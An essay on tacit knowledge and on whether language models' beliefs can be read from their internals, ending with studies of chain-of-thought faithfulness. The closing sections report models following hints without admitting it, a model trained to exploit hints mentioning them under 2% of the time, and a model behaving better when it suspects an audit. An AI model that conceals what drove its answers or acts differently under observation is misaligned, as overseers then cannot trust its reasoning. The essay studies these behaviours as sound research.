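When two grammars allow the same English sentences, native speakers fit both and usually cannot state either. Noam Chomsky and his followers nevertheless held that speakers unconsciously know one particular set of rules. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes as knowledge that people can rarely state and that is mostly inaccessible to consciousness. Quine asked what evidence could show that speakers were using one grammar rather than the other. Asking them which sentences sound right doesn't help, because both grammars allow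 the same ones.

If two ways of reasoning always produce the same outputs, collecting more outputs can't distinguish them. The formulas 2n and 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) agree when n is 1, 2 or 3, but when n is 4 the first gives 8 and the second gives 14. An investigator who has seen only the first three outputs can't tell which of these formulas a machine is using, but the fourth will settle it. However, 2n and n + n agree for every number, so no output will show whether the machine multiplies or adds.

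Quine also considered asking the speakers, but as Carnap pointed out, we have to understand testimony before we can use it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. We could ask native speakers which division is the real one, but we still wouldn't know what would make either answer correct, which is what we wanted to find out.

He still treated the question as meaningful, but he required that any difference between the grammars affect how speakers are disposed to behave in some way other than which sentences they accept. For example, speakers might be willing to transform sentences in some ways and not others. English speakers readily shorten "The old dog slept" to "It slept", which is some evidence that they treat the first three words as a unit.

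### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a detailed account of what such evidence could be in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) describes Evans's example, a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c*...) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H*...). Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

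One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. Another gives the meaning of each name and each predicate and adds a rule for combining them, which takes 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 statements. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker who had memorised the list would agree about all 100 with a speaker who had learnt the parts.

Evans argued that the two speakers still differ in fact. The speaker who learnt the parts has 20 internal states, one for each word. Each sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps to explain how the speaker responds to ten sentences. The speaker who learnt the list has 100 separate states, one for each sentence.

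These structures lead to different patterns of learning. Someone who learns the parts can understand a new sentence after meeting its name and its predicate in other sentences. Ten sentences, starting with Fa, Gb and Hc, are enough to include all 20 words. A learner who could pick out what each word contributes would not need to be taught the other 90 sentences, while someone learning the list would have to learn them one by one.

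The two speakers would also forget differently. One who had learnt the parts and forgot what a refers to would lose ten sentences at once. Forgetting both a and F would remove 19 sentences rather than 20, since Fa contains both. Someone who had learnt the list could lose any ten sentences. If that speaker lost ten at random, the chance that all ten shared a word would be about one in 870 billion, since this is true of only 20 of the roughly 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100.

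A behaviourist could collect much of this evidence, because it concerns what people say and understand. But both speakers get all 100 sentences right, so their present answers are not enough to tell them apart. The investigator has to know how they learnt the language or see what happens when they lose part of their ability. If a brain injury caused the loss, the change in behaviour results from an internal change, even though nobody has examined the brain.

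Developers can run a similar test on a language model. They could train it to answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of Texas, using examples that mention no other city, and then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, El Paso or Lubbock. If all three answers change to "Houston", they probably depend on a shared stored fact. If they remain "Austin", the model may have stored them separately. The test is imperfect because the training might also change how the model reaches its answers.

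Patterns of loss can also mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a speaker has learnt the list but stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient feed the grid, so that a failure of supply wipes out all the sentences containing one word. The speaker then forgets exactly as if they had learnt the parts. Davies responded by looking at revision too. If a speaker learns that the name *a* now refers to someone else and immediately reinterprets all ten sentences containing it, a shared nutrient supply would not explain the change. According to the essay, this probably does not solve the problem, since someone might invent a similar story about revision.

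Such a story would have to become more and more elaborate. A speaker with Davies's grid would presumably still have to learn each sentence separately, so we could detect the list from evidence about learning, even though we couldn't from evidence about loss. Combining different types of evidence rules out hypotheses that fit only one type.

Evans thought a satisfactory account of the brain would be decisive. Wright objected that patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we should accept. If neuroscientists claimed to have found 100 separate states in someone who learnt and forgot sentences in groups of ten, we would suspect they had counted the wrong things. On this view, behavioural evidence is needed to interpret the internal evidence.

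Wright also questioned what the evidence would show about meaning. It supports the claim that one state contributes to every sentence containing a, but someone could accept that as a separate fact about the brain and keep the list as the theory of what the sentences mean. The evidence would then show how the ability is organised, but not that the speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John.

Evans denied that tacit knowledge of this kind is belief. He contrasted a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, while the person can use the belief for many purposes, such as protecting their family or, as Wright suggests, taking a small dose to get out of an obligation. Similarly, a speaker uses their tacit grasp of a word only to produce and understand sentences. By Evans's standard, evidence that a model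 uses an internal state for one task would not show that the model believes anything.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists ran into the same problem in a dispute about what underlies mental images. Some thought that the mind stores visual information in a form much like a picture, and others that it stores abstract propositions, such as that one line meets another at a certain angle. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could never settle the dispute.

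Anderson's reason was that nobody can test a form of representation by itself. A theory makes predictions only once it also specifies the processes that operate on the representation, and a change to the processes can compensate for a change to the representation. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already said that a theory must specify both, but Anderson drew a more sceptical conclusion from this.

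He supported this with a proof. Take a picture theory with three steps. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus s into a picture, a transformation, T, changes the picture, and decoding, D, turns the result into a response. The response is then D(T(E(s))). Now suppose that a function f translates each picture into a different set of propositions and that its inverse, f⁻¹, translates them back. A rival theory can use these steps:

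E*(s) = f(E(s))

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The rival theory predicts the response D*(T*(E*(s))). Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, which leaves D(T(E(s))), so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Their steps also match and come in the same order, so if each step takes as long as its counterpart, the theories predict the same response times too.

Anderson illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, which suggested that they were rotating a mental picture. In a picture theory, the letter can be represented as a grid of ones and zeros, which the mind turns a little at a time until it is upright and then compares with a stored grid.

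A propositional theory can represent an R as a list of its line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the angle of the whole letter. That last angle then changes in small steps until the letter is upright. The theory predicts the same delay without any picture or any translation back and forth. Anderson thought that assuming a number changes slowly was no more arbitrary than assuming a grid rotates slowly.

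The proof depends on some strong assumptions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that it supported Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies Hayes-Roth attributed to Anderson was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This assumption fails if, for example, a picture keeps the exact shade of a red car and the propositions record only that it was red, because the shade cannot be recovered from the propositions. People who stored only those propositions would be worse at picking out the car from others of a slightly different red. Hayes-Roth argued that differences in representation can change performance in kind, and that pictorial theories seemed to differ from propositional ones in this way.

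Pylyshyn objected to treating the mere possibility of a rival theory as a reason for doubt. Physicists accept a well-supported hypothesis even though someone might later think of another that fits the data. A psychologist with comparable evidence could do the same, particularly if the rival theory had no support of its own and merely reproduced the first theory's predictions.

According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn held that the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same outputs is "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much work different inputs require. For example, a program that adds by counting up from the first number needs 3 steps for 40 + 3 but 40 steps for 3 + 40, while a program that adds column by column needs two steps for either sum. Both give the same answers, but a person who took much longer over 3 + 40 than over 40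 + 3 would probably be counting.

Anderson could reply that the column program might pause for longer on some sums. But he accepted that theories with many such adjustments become implausible. He thought a system that deliberately worked below its full speed would be "outrageously inefficient", and that such considerations might show whether people have one type of representation or several. He doubted they could show what the types were.

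Response times are less useful for language models. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers, so it would take about as long to output "Austin" whether it inferred Texas first or used a shortcut. Investigators can use other signs of difficulty, such as which questions a model gets wrong and how much it needs to write before it answers correctly.

Anderson allowed that physiological data might settle the matter in principle. He thought that if researchers looked at a brain and saw a grid that corresponded to the picture of an object, it would be excessive to doubt it. The evidence in 1978 was much less direct. Some studies suggested that the right half of the brain was better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but Anderson pointed out that both halves might use propositions and differ only in the procedures they apply to them. People who study neural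 networks have much better access than he expected psychologists to get, though they still have to interpret what they record.

### Whether anyone has to look inside

Block's argument is about what makes something reasoning. Even if the process matters as much as he claimed, people may be able to find out what kind of process it is without inspecting it. Whether a painting is a Vermeer depends on who painted it, but experts can often tell from other evidence, without having watched him paint.

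Block himself relied on behavioural evidence to argue that people are not lookup machines. He said that his readers would easily think of responses to his arguments, and that nobody could seriously suppose someone had long ago recorded both the arguments and the responses in their brains. He added that experiments in cognitive psychology provided overwhelming evidence against the idea. Most such experiments at the time measured people's answers, errors and response times. His argument that inner processes matter therefore gives no reason to think that only internal measurements can reveal them.

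The results of tests on a finite set of inputs will always fit more than one process, but a single result can still rule out many of them. Anderson pointed out that an experiment that refutes a theory also refutes every theory that makes the same predictions. He also had some sympathy for the feeling that the difference between two such theories is almost meaningless. An auditor who only wants to know what a model will do could ignore a difference that never affected its behaviour. Auditors have more reason to worry about processes that give the same answers to the questions they have asked but different answers to others, as a one-hour table would in the second hour.

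It is harder to tell from behaviour how a speaker or model reached a particular answer. A speaker of Evans's language might have learnt all the parts and also know Fa by heart, having heard it hundreds of times. They would understand new sentences and learn new words just as someone who knew only the parts would, so those abilities would not show whether they had worked out the meaning of Fa on a given occasion or remembered it. Similarly, a model might answer correctly about hundreds of obscure Texan towns by identifying the state first, and still have a stored shortcut for Dallas.

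## The dispute over reading beliefs and intentions from a language model's internals

Evans and Anderson were writing about people, whose brains nobody could read in any detail. Anyone with a language model's weights can record every number it computes, but philosophers disagree about how much this helps to identify its beliefs and intentions. Some think the model's internals are the best place to look. Others think the internals are hard to interpret until someone has watched the model act in many different situations.

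### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers argues for "propositional interpretability", which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. A lending system that believes banks often refuse loans to members of some group is very different from one that has this as a goal, but a list of active concepts would not show the difference.

Chalmers traces the project to the 1970s, when Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied with a similar problem about an imaginary man called Karl, but gave the investigator all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Lewis said this was not a real-life task, because nobody could know that much about a person. Chalmers thinks it is close to a real-life task for AI systems, since researchers can know almost everything about the computation.

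He therefore proposes "thought logging", which would turn a record of a system's computation into a running list of its attitudes. His example is a chess player, whose log might look roughly like this:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement (80% confident): queen to f8 wins.
- Goal: play queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

The log resembles a chain of thought, but an investigator would derive it from the system's computation instead of from what the system wrote. The log could not be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones. Better versions would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

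To get from activations to a log, an investigator needs a way to tell what an internal state represents. Most theories use one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably accompanies, so a pattern that appears when the input concerns cats probably represents cats. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. If strengthening the pattern makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also evidence that the pattern represents cats. Chalmers says that the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the use principle works better for those concepts but leaves many cases undecided.

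Behaviour therefore limits what an accurate log can contain, even though the log comes from internal data. Chalmers thinks the meanings of "belief" and "desire" probably include the idea that a system does what it believes will achieve what it desires. If a log recorded that the chess player wanted to win and knew how, but the player kept making other moves, we would have good reason to distrust the log.

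Some critics argue that AI systems have no beliefs because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a less demanding notion, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. He concedes that nobody has a complete theory of what gives internal states their content, and that a sophisticated system might find ways to evade logging.

### Looking inside because behaviour is thin

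A more practical argument for internal evidence is that the usual methods of finding out what someone believes do not work on language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) discuss a standard test for people, which is to offer someone either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true and see which bet they choose. A model can't receive the dollar, and it might not care about money if it could. They also note that models mostly produce text, without a body or long-term plans. But researchers can read and change a model's activations, then restart it with no memory of earlier tests.

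They therefore propose looking for an internal marker of truth, a way the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to determine its output. They do not say that belief always requires such a marker. People have successfully explained each other's actions by beliefs with almost no access to each other's brains.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) distinguishes two views of belief. Interpretationists such as Dennett think a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Representationalists think it also needs internal states that stand for things and play the right part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act.

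Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a small change to a prompt can produce a very different answer. One might reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. If the second reply is right, the model may often say things it does not believe. They expect representationalists to settle such questions more easily, because behavioural evidence about models is limited while access to their internals is "perfect".

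That comparison has become less lopsided since 2024, because many models now work as agents that search the web, run code and send emails, and these actions are further evidence. The access is also perfect only in a limited sense. As Herrmann and Levinstein say, researchers can see all the low-level numbers, but the methods the model carries out with them remain opaque.

### Four conditions for a belief

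Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that seems to mark sentences as true. Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for calling it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The pattern should mostly be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same result when someone rephrases a sentence, and it should work for combinations of sentences.
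- **Uniformity.** The same pattern should mark truth in different domains, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model should use the pattern in producing its output.

A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call the pattern a belief.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a detector reads a model's beliefs, because researchers can test it only on settled facts. For those facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so the detector could be tracking one of those instead. Herrmann and Levinstein found that detectors that did well on plain statements failed when the statements contained "not".

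Coherence is easier to test because it can be checked without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs should treat exactly one of "even" and "odd" as true. However, a detector that passes this test might be tracking what is true in a certain imaginary world, which is just as coherent as what is actually true. Requiring that the model use the information helps to exclude patterns that a detector can read but that don't affect what the model does.

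Accuracy is also open to question as a condition for belief, since a person can hold many false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could have very inaccurate beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence. They ask for accuracy instead of reasonableness partly because it is much easier to test, and partly because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed. They suggest starting with true beliefs and extending the method to false ones later. An auditor checking whether a model mistakenly believed it was being tested would need that extension.

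Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for examining a model's internals. A model that interviews job applicants might reject someone because of their race and write a respectable justification. Without checking the model's internal reasons, they argue, we have no good way to ensure that the justification matches them. But they also say that measuring beliefs is not always necessary for trust, for example when a system reliably reports how uncertain it is.

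### Grzankowski's case against judging by outputs

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects that these tests work for children and animals only because we already know a lot about those subjects. When a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, we can reasonably infer intelligence because its brain resembles ours in relevant ways and evolution helps explain why. We have no such background for a language model, which has also trained on a vast amount of internet text, so the same performance is weaker evidence of intelligence.

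Grzankowski also worries about mimicry. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. Grzankowski grants that investigators discovered this through behavioural tests, using blinkers and questioners who did not know the answers. But he agrees with Block that a system could pass any such test by an unintelligent process.

He holds that intelligence requires a system to use symbols because of what they mean. He borrows an account of this from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a creature has an internal state that reliably accompanies fruit hanging overhead. If the creature learns to reach up when it is in this state, and learns this because the state indicates fruit, then the state represents fruit and its meaning helps explain the reaching.

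Grzankowski applies this standard to two studies of small models. In one, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences, such as one in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model completed the sentence with "Mary". The researchers found a set of components that seemed to identify the names, discard any name that appeared twice, and output the remaining one. Grzankowski thinks this looks more like mechanical pattern matching than an understanding of giving.

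In the other study, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They could still work out from the model's activations which squares were occupied. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that suited the new board. If this interpretation is right, Grzankowski says, the model has "a real spark of intelligence".

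The study of names shows how internal evidence can reveal a shortcut behind a correct answer, but behaviour might have revealed it too. Given the text "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so the shopkeeper gave a bottle of milk to", a system that only discarded repeated names would wrongly answer "Mary". The internal analysis makes it much easier to think of this test. But if the model answered "John", we would learn only that it had some other method available, not which method it had used on the original sentence.

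### Friedman and Duede's objection

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that much of this research starts in the wrong place. They describe its usual method as matching a representation to a role. A researcher writes separate lists of what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do, then picks an internal state and checks which list it fits. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions are one such list.

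Friedman and Duede mainly object that such a list may not exclude states that only resemble beliefs. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. An agent might plan a delivery route on the assumption that a bridge is closed because it believes this, or only as a precaution because a late delivery would be costly. Either way, the assumption affects the agent's output, fits with its other assumptions and can appear in many kinds of task.

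We can distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. If the agent starts using the bridge once we tell it that lateness no longer matters, it had probably only accepted the closure. An agent that believed the bridge was closed should change its mind when it sees new evidence, such as a picture of traffic crossing the bridge, and not because the stakes have changed. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction. A probe trained to separate true statements like "China is bigger than the Vatican" from false ones like "Russia is smaller than Hungary" has had no training examples that distinguish belief from acceptance.

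Friedman and Duede raise a similar worry about intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined experiments in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet and represented a possible final word before reaching it. A model that had apparently settled on "hat" was still influenced by "cat", so Williams doubted that it had committed itself in the way a human intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan open and let it affect how they carry out their main plan. They argue that we cannot tell whether the model was doing this by looking at the two representations in isolation, but they do not claim that it was.

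They draw a parallel with a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues, which criticised neuroscientists for studying circuits without enough attention to behaviour. The paper argues that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that birds can fly. It also discusses fish that find objects in the dark by producing electric fields. Researchers had been applying signals across the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and learnt that such broad signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

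Friedman and Duede propose studying how models behave across many contexts instead of matching states to lists. Researchers can vary the training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools a model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. The tests should be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if it lacked the ability or trait being tested.

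One of Friedman and Duede's examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. The models then took part in a debate, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about the subject. When the researchers repeated the questions and choices, both the stated views and the actions had shifted. This is useful to know before deploying a model for long conversations. But the models might have changed their minds, or they might have been going along with what the conversation seemed to call for, and even their choices don't automatically distinguish belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede say the finding can stand without any reference to genuine beliefs.

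Friedman and Duede say internal methods may produce important results but are not "the whole or even the largest part of the story". Their objection seems to apply more to how people have used probes than to internal evidence itself. A researcher could record the delivery agent's activations while changing the stakes and the evidence, and look for a state that responds to one but not the other. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for such a probe would be a research task in itself. The researcher would still have to know which situations separate the two attitudes before looking for them in the activations, which is their main point.

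Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend a similar combination of mechanistic and behavioural approaches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, calling the division between the two "at best, misleading". Researchers often learn what a component does by altering it and watching the output, and a model's unusual mistakes can suggest which mechanism to look for.

### Stronger claims for behaviour

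In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, that it has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind. They also reject the inference from "it predicts the next word" to "it just predicts the next word", because describing a mechanism does not show that nothing else is true of the system. They compare it to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

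According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever hold that the results of mechanistic research are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits. A scientist who studied only the firing of neurons would never find this module, even though explaining how the brain works would require it.

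This shows that examining only certain parts of a system can miss something important. It is less clear that this counts against all internal evidence about language models. A model's output depends only on its input, its weights, the computation that uses them and the software's choice of a token, so a module that affected the output would have to be somewhere in that computation. The module might be an overall pattern that nobody would notice by examining components individually, but researchers could still look for it. The claim that internal results are not necessary is easier to accept, at least for simple stored facts such as where Dallas is.

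Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also ties belief to behaviour but is more cautious about applying the word to language models. A bare model only computes probabilities for the next token. Shanahan thinks it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs, because "the very idea of belief is bound up with behaviour". We learnt to use the word for people and animals that investigate the world and adjust what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, which a simple chatbot can't do.

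Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains the ability to see, use tools and control a body. His claim is about how to use the word, and he does not deny that models have some hidden ingredient of belief. His view allows activations to count as evidence, but it implies that putting the same model, with the same activations, into a robot could make it more appropriate to speak of its beliefs.

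### Whether the evidence could fix a single answer

Both sides face the objection that several sets of beliefs and desires might fit all the evidence equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this old problem from Quine and Davidson to thought logging. If many incompatible logs fit the evidence, there may be no single sequence of thoughts to recover, and any log will partly reflect the choices of whoever produced it.

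Two different logs can explain the same move by Chalmers's chess player. In one, the player wants to win and believes that moving its queen to f8 will win; in the other, it wants to lose and believes that the same move will lose. If the second log reverses all the player's other judgements in the same way, both will explain the whole game. Reading the activations may not at first show which log is correct. If researchers find that the player computes a number for each possible move and always chooses the move with the highest number, they can label that number either "chance of winning" or "chance of losing".

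The number is high for moves that tend to win, so according to the information principle it represents winning. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition gives the same result, since under the second log the player would be wrong about almost every position. These are good reasons to prefer the first log, but they come from a theory of interpretation and not from the activations alone. According to the abstract, defenders of thought logging must either justify strict constraints of this kind or give up the view that the best interpretation determines what attitudes a system has.

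Evidence can also reduce the number of candidate interpretations. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of each Othello square as black, white or empty, but simple probes failed to find one. Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked if the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or empty, from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A black piece is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. Grzankowski takes this as a sign that careful experiments can narrow down what a state represents, while Friedman and Duede take it as a warning that researchers tend to find the concepts they bring with them. Both seem right, because the first researchers assumed the wrong concepts and a further experiment on the model's internals revealed the mistake.

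### Questions about belief and questions about evidence

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace many disagreements about these models to deeper ones about the nature of language and cognition. Some of the arguments over reading beliefs from a model's internals are of this kind. An interpretationist and a representationalist could agree about everything a model computes and does, and still disagree about whether it has beliefs. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that a mind needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it, and no probe could refute that view. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions of belief and that arguments over which one should be called "belief" are at least partly verbal.

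Friedman and Duede's disagreement with Herrmann and Levinstein is mostly about evidence. Both pairs think beliefs guide what a system does, but they differ over where to start looking for them. Further research could show who is right, for example by testing whether a probe built on true and false sentences still works when the stakes change. Grzankowski says that intelligence depends on the process behind an answer, and he also makes a claim about evidence, that outputs are poor evidence of that process. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

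A claim about the route a model took to its answer can avoid most of this dispute. Researchers can replace a model's internal pattern for Texas with its pattern for California and see whether its answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A philosopher who denies that models believe anything can accept the result, because the claim is only that one internal state helped to cause another.

The researchers need some view about the pattern's content, since they call it "Texas". It might instead stand for Dallas, or for text with a Texan flavour, but these labels predict different things. If the pattern stands for Texas, it should also appear when the question mentions Houston, and replacing it should change the model's answer about the state's governor as well as its capital. If two labels predict all the same causes and effects for the pattern, choosing between them makes no difference to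 the route.

What researchers find also depends on how finely they divide up the computation. One analysis might find a single feature for Texas, and a more detailed one might find separate features for its cities, politics and geography. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always one true division. Biologists, similarly, can describe the same body in terms of organs or cells. Two researchers might therefore describe the route differently without disagreeing, as long as they predict the same results when someone changes part of it.

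Claims about a model's attitudes and motives are harder to separate from these disputes. If an auditor says a model suspected a test, it matters whether the model believed it was being tested or accepted this as the safest assumption. Either state could make it behave better during the audit than in ordinary use. But a model that had only accepted the assumption might drop it when caution had serious drawbacks, even if it had learnt nothing new about whether it was being tested.

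## Experiments on whether written reasoning matches the reasoning used

Researchers can set aside questions about belief and test the narrower claim that a model's chain of thought leaves out something that affected its answer. They mostly use two methods, neither of which requires looking inside the model. In the first, they add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. In the second, they cut short or corrupt the chain of thought and check whether the answer stays the same.

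### Adding a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the first method in 2023. In one experiment, they showed models sample multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct one was always in the same position, and then asked a new question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

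Later studies mostly follow the same steps, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. A researcher asks a model 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and records its answers. The researcher then asks them all again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" or similar, and always naming an option the model did not choose the first time. Suppose the model switches to the named option on 120 questions, switches to a different option on 20, and keeps its answer on the other 360. The researcher reads the 120 chains of thought that ended in the named option and finds that 42 mention the professor. The acknowledgement rate is

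42 ÷ 120 = 35%.

Some of those 120 answers would have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on a second try. The other 20 switches went to the two options that neither the model nor the professor had picked, about 10 to each. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, about 10 of the 120 were also due to chance. Excluding those 10 leaves 42 of 110, or 38%.

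The researcher has learnt something about the causes of the model's answers from its outputs alone. Only the hint changed between the two rounds, and answers moved to the named option far more often than to the others, so the hint must have had an effect. At least 68 chains of thought didn't mention the hint. If a faithful explanation must include every factor that made a crucial difference, those chains were unfaithful, and showing this requires no internal measurement. The conclusion is less certain for any single question, but the researcher could test it by asking that question many times with and without the hint.

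Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 to test models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they tried six types of hint, and that when a hint influenced a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it learnt to use them more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

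Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Some hints cited an expert or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, while others appeared to leak the answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and it acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

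For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a different standard for acknowledgement may explain the difference. The standard clearly matters, because Young used two procedures and they gave very different results. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. The other counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement. For hints that cited an expert, the key phrases gave a rate of 97.3% and Claude's judgments gave 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the expert, but Claude often judged that their reasoning did not depend on the expert's opinion.

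Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the same problem when it repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models. With the much older Claude 3 Opus as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was close to the published one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged far more of the same chains faithful. Nobody knows which judge was right, so an acknowledgement rate means little without the rule used to compute it.

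Redwood Research found that every model it tested still followed hints, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though Claude models did so less often than before. Anthropic had said in its reports on several newer models that hint tests no longer worked because the models had largely stopped following hints. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the wrong hints they followed, but OpenAI shows only summaries of their reasoning, so they may have mentioned more of the hints in the full text.

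All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from a flaw in the test. A model that gets a question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without using the hint, and the test then counts the response as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint. Redwood Research asked each of these questions several times without a hint and dropped those that the model ever answered correctly, which reduced the gap to 19 points.

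Acknowledgement rates also exclude most of what models write. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their original answer in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading hint. Earlier studies treated these cases as faithful, but many of the chains of thought don't mention the hint either. A model might have considered and rejected the hint without writing this down.

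*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) counted every case, whether or not the answer changed, so its rate is a different quantity from those above. Eleven models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. In the invented example, if the model also mentioned the professor in 58 of the 380 cases where it did not follow the hint, the rate over all cases would be (42 + 58) ÷ 500, or 20%.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question suggests there was something to notice. In another experiment, Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, and software classified 68.2% of their responses as reporting one when there was none. The software looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it may have counted sentences like "I notice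 no hints here". Either way, a model's agreement that it saw a hint is weak evidence of what it did earlier.

### Contradictions that nobody prompted

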